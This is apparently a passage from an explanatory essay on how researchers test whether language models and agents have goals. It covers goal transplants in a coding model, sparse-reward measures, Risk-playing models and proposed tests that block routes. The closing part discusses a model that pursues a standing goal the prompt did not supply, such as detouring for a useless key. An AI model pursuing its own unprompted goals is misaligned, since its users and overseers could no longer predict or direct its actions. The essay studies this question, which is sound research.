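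This is a sensible way to distinguish a mistaken belief from the lack of a goal. A person who walks the wrong way to the station because she thinks it has moved is still trying to get there. But the model has only four moves to choose from, and in an open grid two of them are often equally good, so some wrong moves would fit the recovered map by chance. The prompt also contained the goal's position, so a model asked only to describe the grid might carry the same information. The evidence would be better if altering that information in the model changed its moves. When the researchers tried this, the moves changed only when they altered every layer of the network at once.

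### Transplanting a subgoal

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success with this kind of intervention. They studied a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, as it worked through lists of two to four small programming jobs, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads (components that bring information from earlier text to the current position) whose combined output encodes the next job.

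The researchers fed this output into a separate run of the model and asked what operation was under way. At the end of the preceding line, the answer matched the next operation about 60% of the time. By the indentation of the new line, before any code for that operation, it matched over 90% of the time. When the researchers transplanted the encoding from a Python program into a C++ program, the model wrote the same operation in C++ in up to 96% of cases. Another language model judged the matches and accepted partial ones, so these figures are somewhat high, but the transplants are much stronger evidence than a probe alone that the encoding guides what the model does.

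Sen Sharma and colleagues require a goal to precede the action, to allow different means, and to persist. By persisting, they mean that the encoding of the goal lasts while the model writes the code, not that the model recovers after a disturbance. They note that models of this size do not robustly overcome unexpected obstacles. The transplants are therefore evidence of plasticity, at least across programming languages, but not of persistence in the sense of recovery.

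A code generator with a menu would meet all three requirements. If someone selects "palindrome check", the generator stores that item's number before it writes anything, looks up the Python or C++ version, and keeps the number until it has finished. Copying the number from one run to another would transfer the "goal", yet few people would say that the generator wants to check for palindromes.

Information can travel only a limited way through the network's layers, so the model can't simply carry an intention from one token to the next. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it keeps to its job by repeatedly rereading the task in the prompt, comparing it with the code so far, and doing what remains. In support, they found that changing what the attention heads read from the task description partway through a job made the model switch to a different one. Comparing the task with the code resembles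 the error signal of a homing torpedo, with a written instruction in place of the ship's sound.

### Sparse training and talk of winning

An older proposal concerned how a model had learned. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, reasoned that a system that does well when rewards are rare has to look far ahead. They compared the probability of getting a given policy by choosing near-optimal policies for sparse rewards with the probability of getting it from rewards spread everywhere. A classifier can estimate the ratio. If the two sources are equally likely beforehand and the classifier gives a policy probability *p* of coming from sparse rewards, then

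G = *p* / (1 − *p*).

A policy with *p* = 0.8 would have a goal-directedness of 4.

To apply this to language models, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned three versions of Llama 2 on mathematics problems. One learned from its errors on every token, one from its errors on ten random tokens, and one from its error on a single random token. A classifier that used the models' internal activity could tell them apart, even when it had been trained on a different set of problems, and it placed the ten-token version between the other two.

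But that difference may have nothing to do with goals. A model that learns from one token per text is still learning to predict text that someone else wrote. It gets less correction, and nothing in the training makes it look further ahead. Neither kind of training gives it a goal by Butlin's criterion. The experiment also doesn't test persistence or plasticity, because nobody disturbs the models or gives them an end to reach.

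In their reinforcement-learning experiments, Xu and Rivera worried that a classifier might be measuring how much training a policy had received. In a taxi-driving game, they took trained policies and randomly changed about half of the actions that left the taxi where it was. A classifier meant to distinguish reward-seeking policies from random ones rated the altered policies above the originals. Random changes can therefore raise the score, which makes it an unreliable sign of a goal.

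A simpler measure is how often a model mentions its goal. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) describes games of Risk between models from four developers, with 946 saved plans. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, and the other models mentioned it in 0.4% to 3.1% of theirs. Gemini also mentioned it more often as it approached victory, and did so on every turn when it held at least 20 territories.

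Players gained an average of 5.2 territories in turns when they mentioned the objective and 4.1 in other turns. But most of the mentions presumably came from Gemini, and many came when it was already strong, so mentioning the objective may not have helped. A script that printed "I must win" at the top of every plan and then attacked at random would score 100% on this measure, while a good player can try to win without writing it down each turn.

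### Trivial controls and blocked routes

Benchmarks for agents mostly reward success and efficiency. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe a common navigation score, which divides the length of the shortest path by the length of the path taken for each successful run. The score resembles Lee and McShea's measure of plasticity and has the same limitation, which is that a machine can get full marks by replaying a recorded route.

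A fair test would give machines like this the same task as the language model. Suppose an agent must correct a report and get it to a colleague. It normally uses email, but a shared folder would also work. In some runs, the testers restore the uncorrected report after the agent has begun. In others, they switch off email. The table shows the results we would expect.

| System | Nothing goes wrong | The corrections disappear | Email stops working |
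|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | delivers the report | sends the uncorrected report | fails |
| Lookup table of earlier runs | delivers the report | fails if the situation is new | fails if the situation is new |
| Rule that corrects errors, then emails | delivers the report | corrects it again | keeps trying email |
| Agent that pursues delivery | delivers the report | corrects it again | uses the folder |

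Restoring the old report tests persistence, and switching off email tests plasticity. Like a thermostat, the error-correcting rule recovers from the disturbance it was built for, but it has no other way to deliver the report when email is off. If a language model does no better than this rule, the test gives us no more reason to ascribe a goal to the model than to the rule.

*Exploring Exploration* (2020) describes an experiment comparing children with reinforcement learners. Participants explore a maze, find a goal in it, and then have to find the goal again with the best route blocked. The researchers predicted that participants who had followed a trail of small rewards would be quicker at first but slower once the route was blocked, and that some of the programs might never find another way.

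Blocking a route is not enough by itself, because a programmer could add "if email fails, use the folder" to the script, and a large enough lookup table could cover any list of obstacles. The testers should therefore choose unusual obstacles after the system is complete. This matters especially for language models, whose training text is full of advice about broken email. Changing the goal while keeping the obstacle also helps. If the colleague no longer needs the report and the agent still puts it in the folder, the agent was reacting to the fault rather than trying to deliver the report.

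Two further precautions would prevent a test from missing a goal that the agent has. First, asking the agent directly to use the folder would show whether it can, an approach similar to that of Everitt and colleagues. Second, the obstacle should be a fault rather than a prohibition, because an agent that stops when somebody forbids the next step may want both to deliver the report and to follow the rules.

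*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes tests that intervene inside a system to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about it. Storing and stabilising seem to need separate tests. We can test for storage by changing the information at a suspected location and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did with their transplants. Testing for stabilisation requires disturbing the stored information and checking whether the system restores it.

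A thermostat stores its target in the position of the dial, but does not turn the dial back if someone moves it. The coding model may be slightly better at keeping its goal, because if it keeps rereading its task, a brief disturbance to its internal encoding should disappear at the next reading. But if someone rewrites the prompt, the model has no copy of the old goal to restore.

### Prompted goals and standing goals

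In nearly all these experiments, the goal comes from the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measured only the pursuit of that goal, and that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly. A model that measures each block only once could be pursuing one of those aims effectively, and its low score would then reflect a conflict between two goals.

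Everitt and colleagues suggest that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model, because the models ranked similarly across tasks. If they are right, the property is more like diligence than like a goal. A diligent builder works equally hard on a school or a prison, whichever the client orders, and we can't infer from her diligence what she would build for herself.

A standing goal would be an outcome that a system works towards under many prompts that don't mention it, including some that ask for something else. The closest candidate in these experiments is the useless key, since collecting it did nothing for the task, but it is a weak one because the model usually left the key alone when there was no door. Researchers could test it by making the key harder to reach, or by renaming it so that it no longer suggested a game. If the model then stopped collecting it, an association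 with the word would be the better explanation. If the model made long detours for the key in many different tasks and found new routes when the old ones were blocked, that would be evidence of a goal that the prompt had not supplied.
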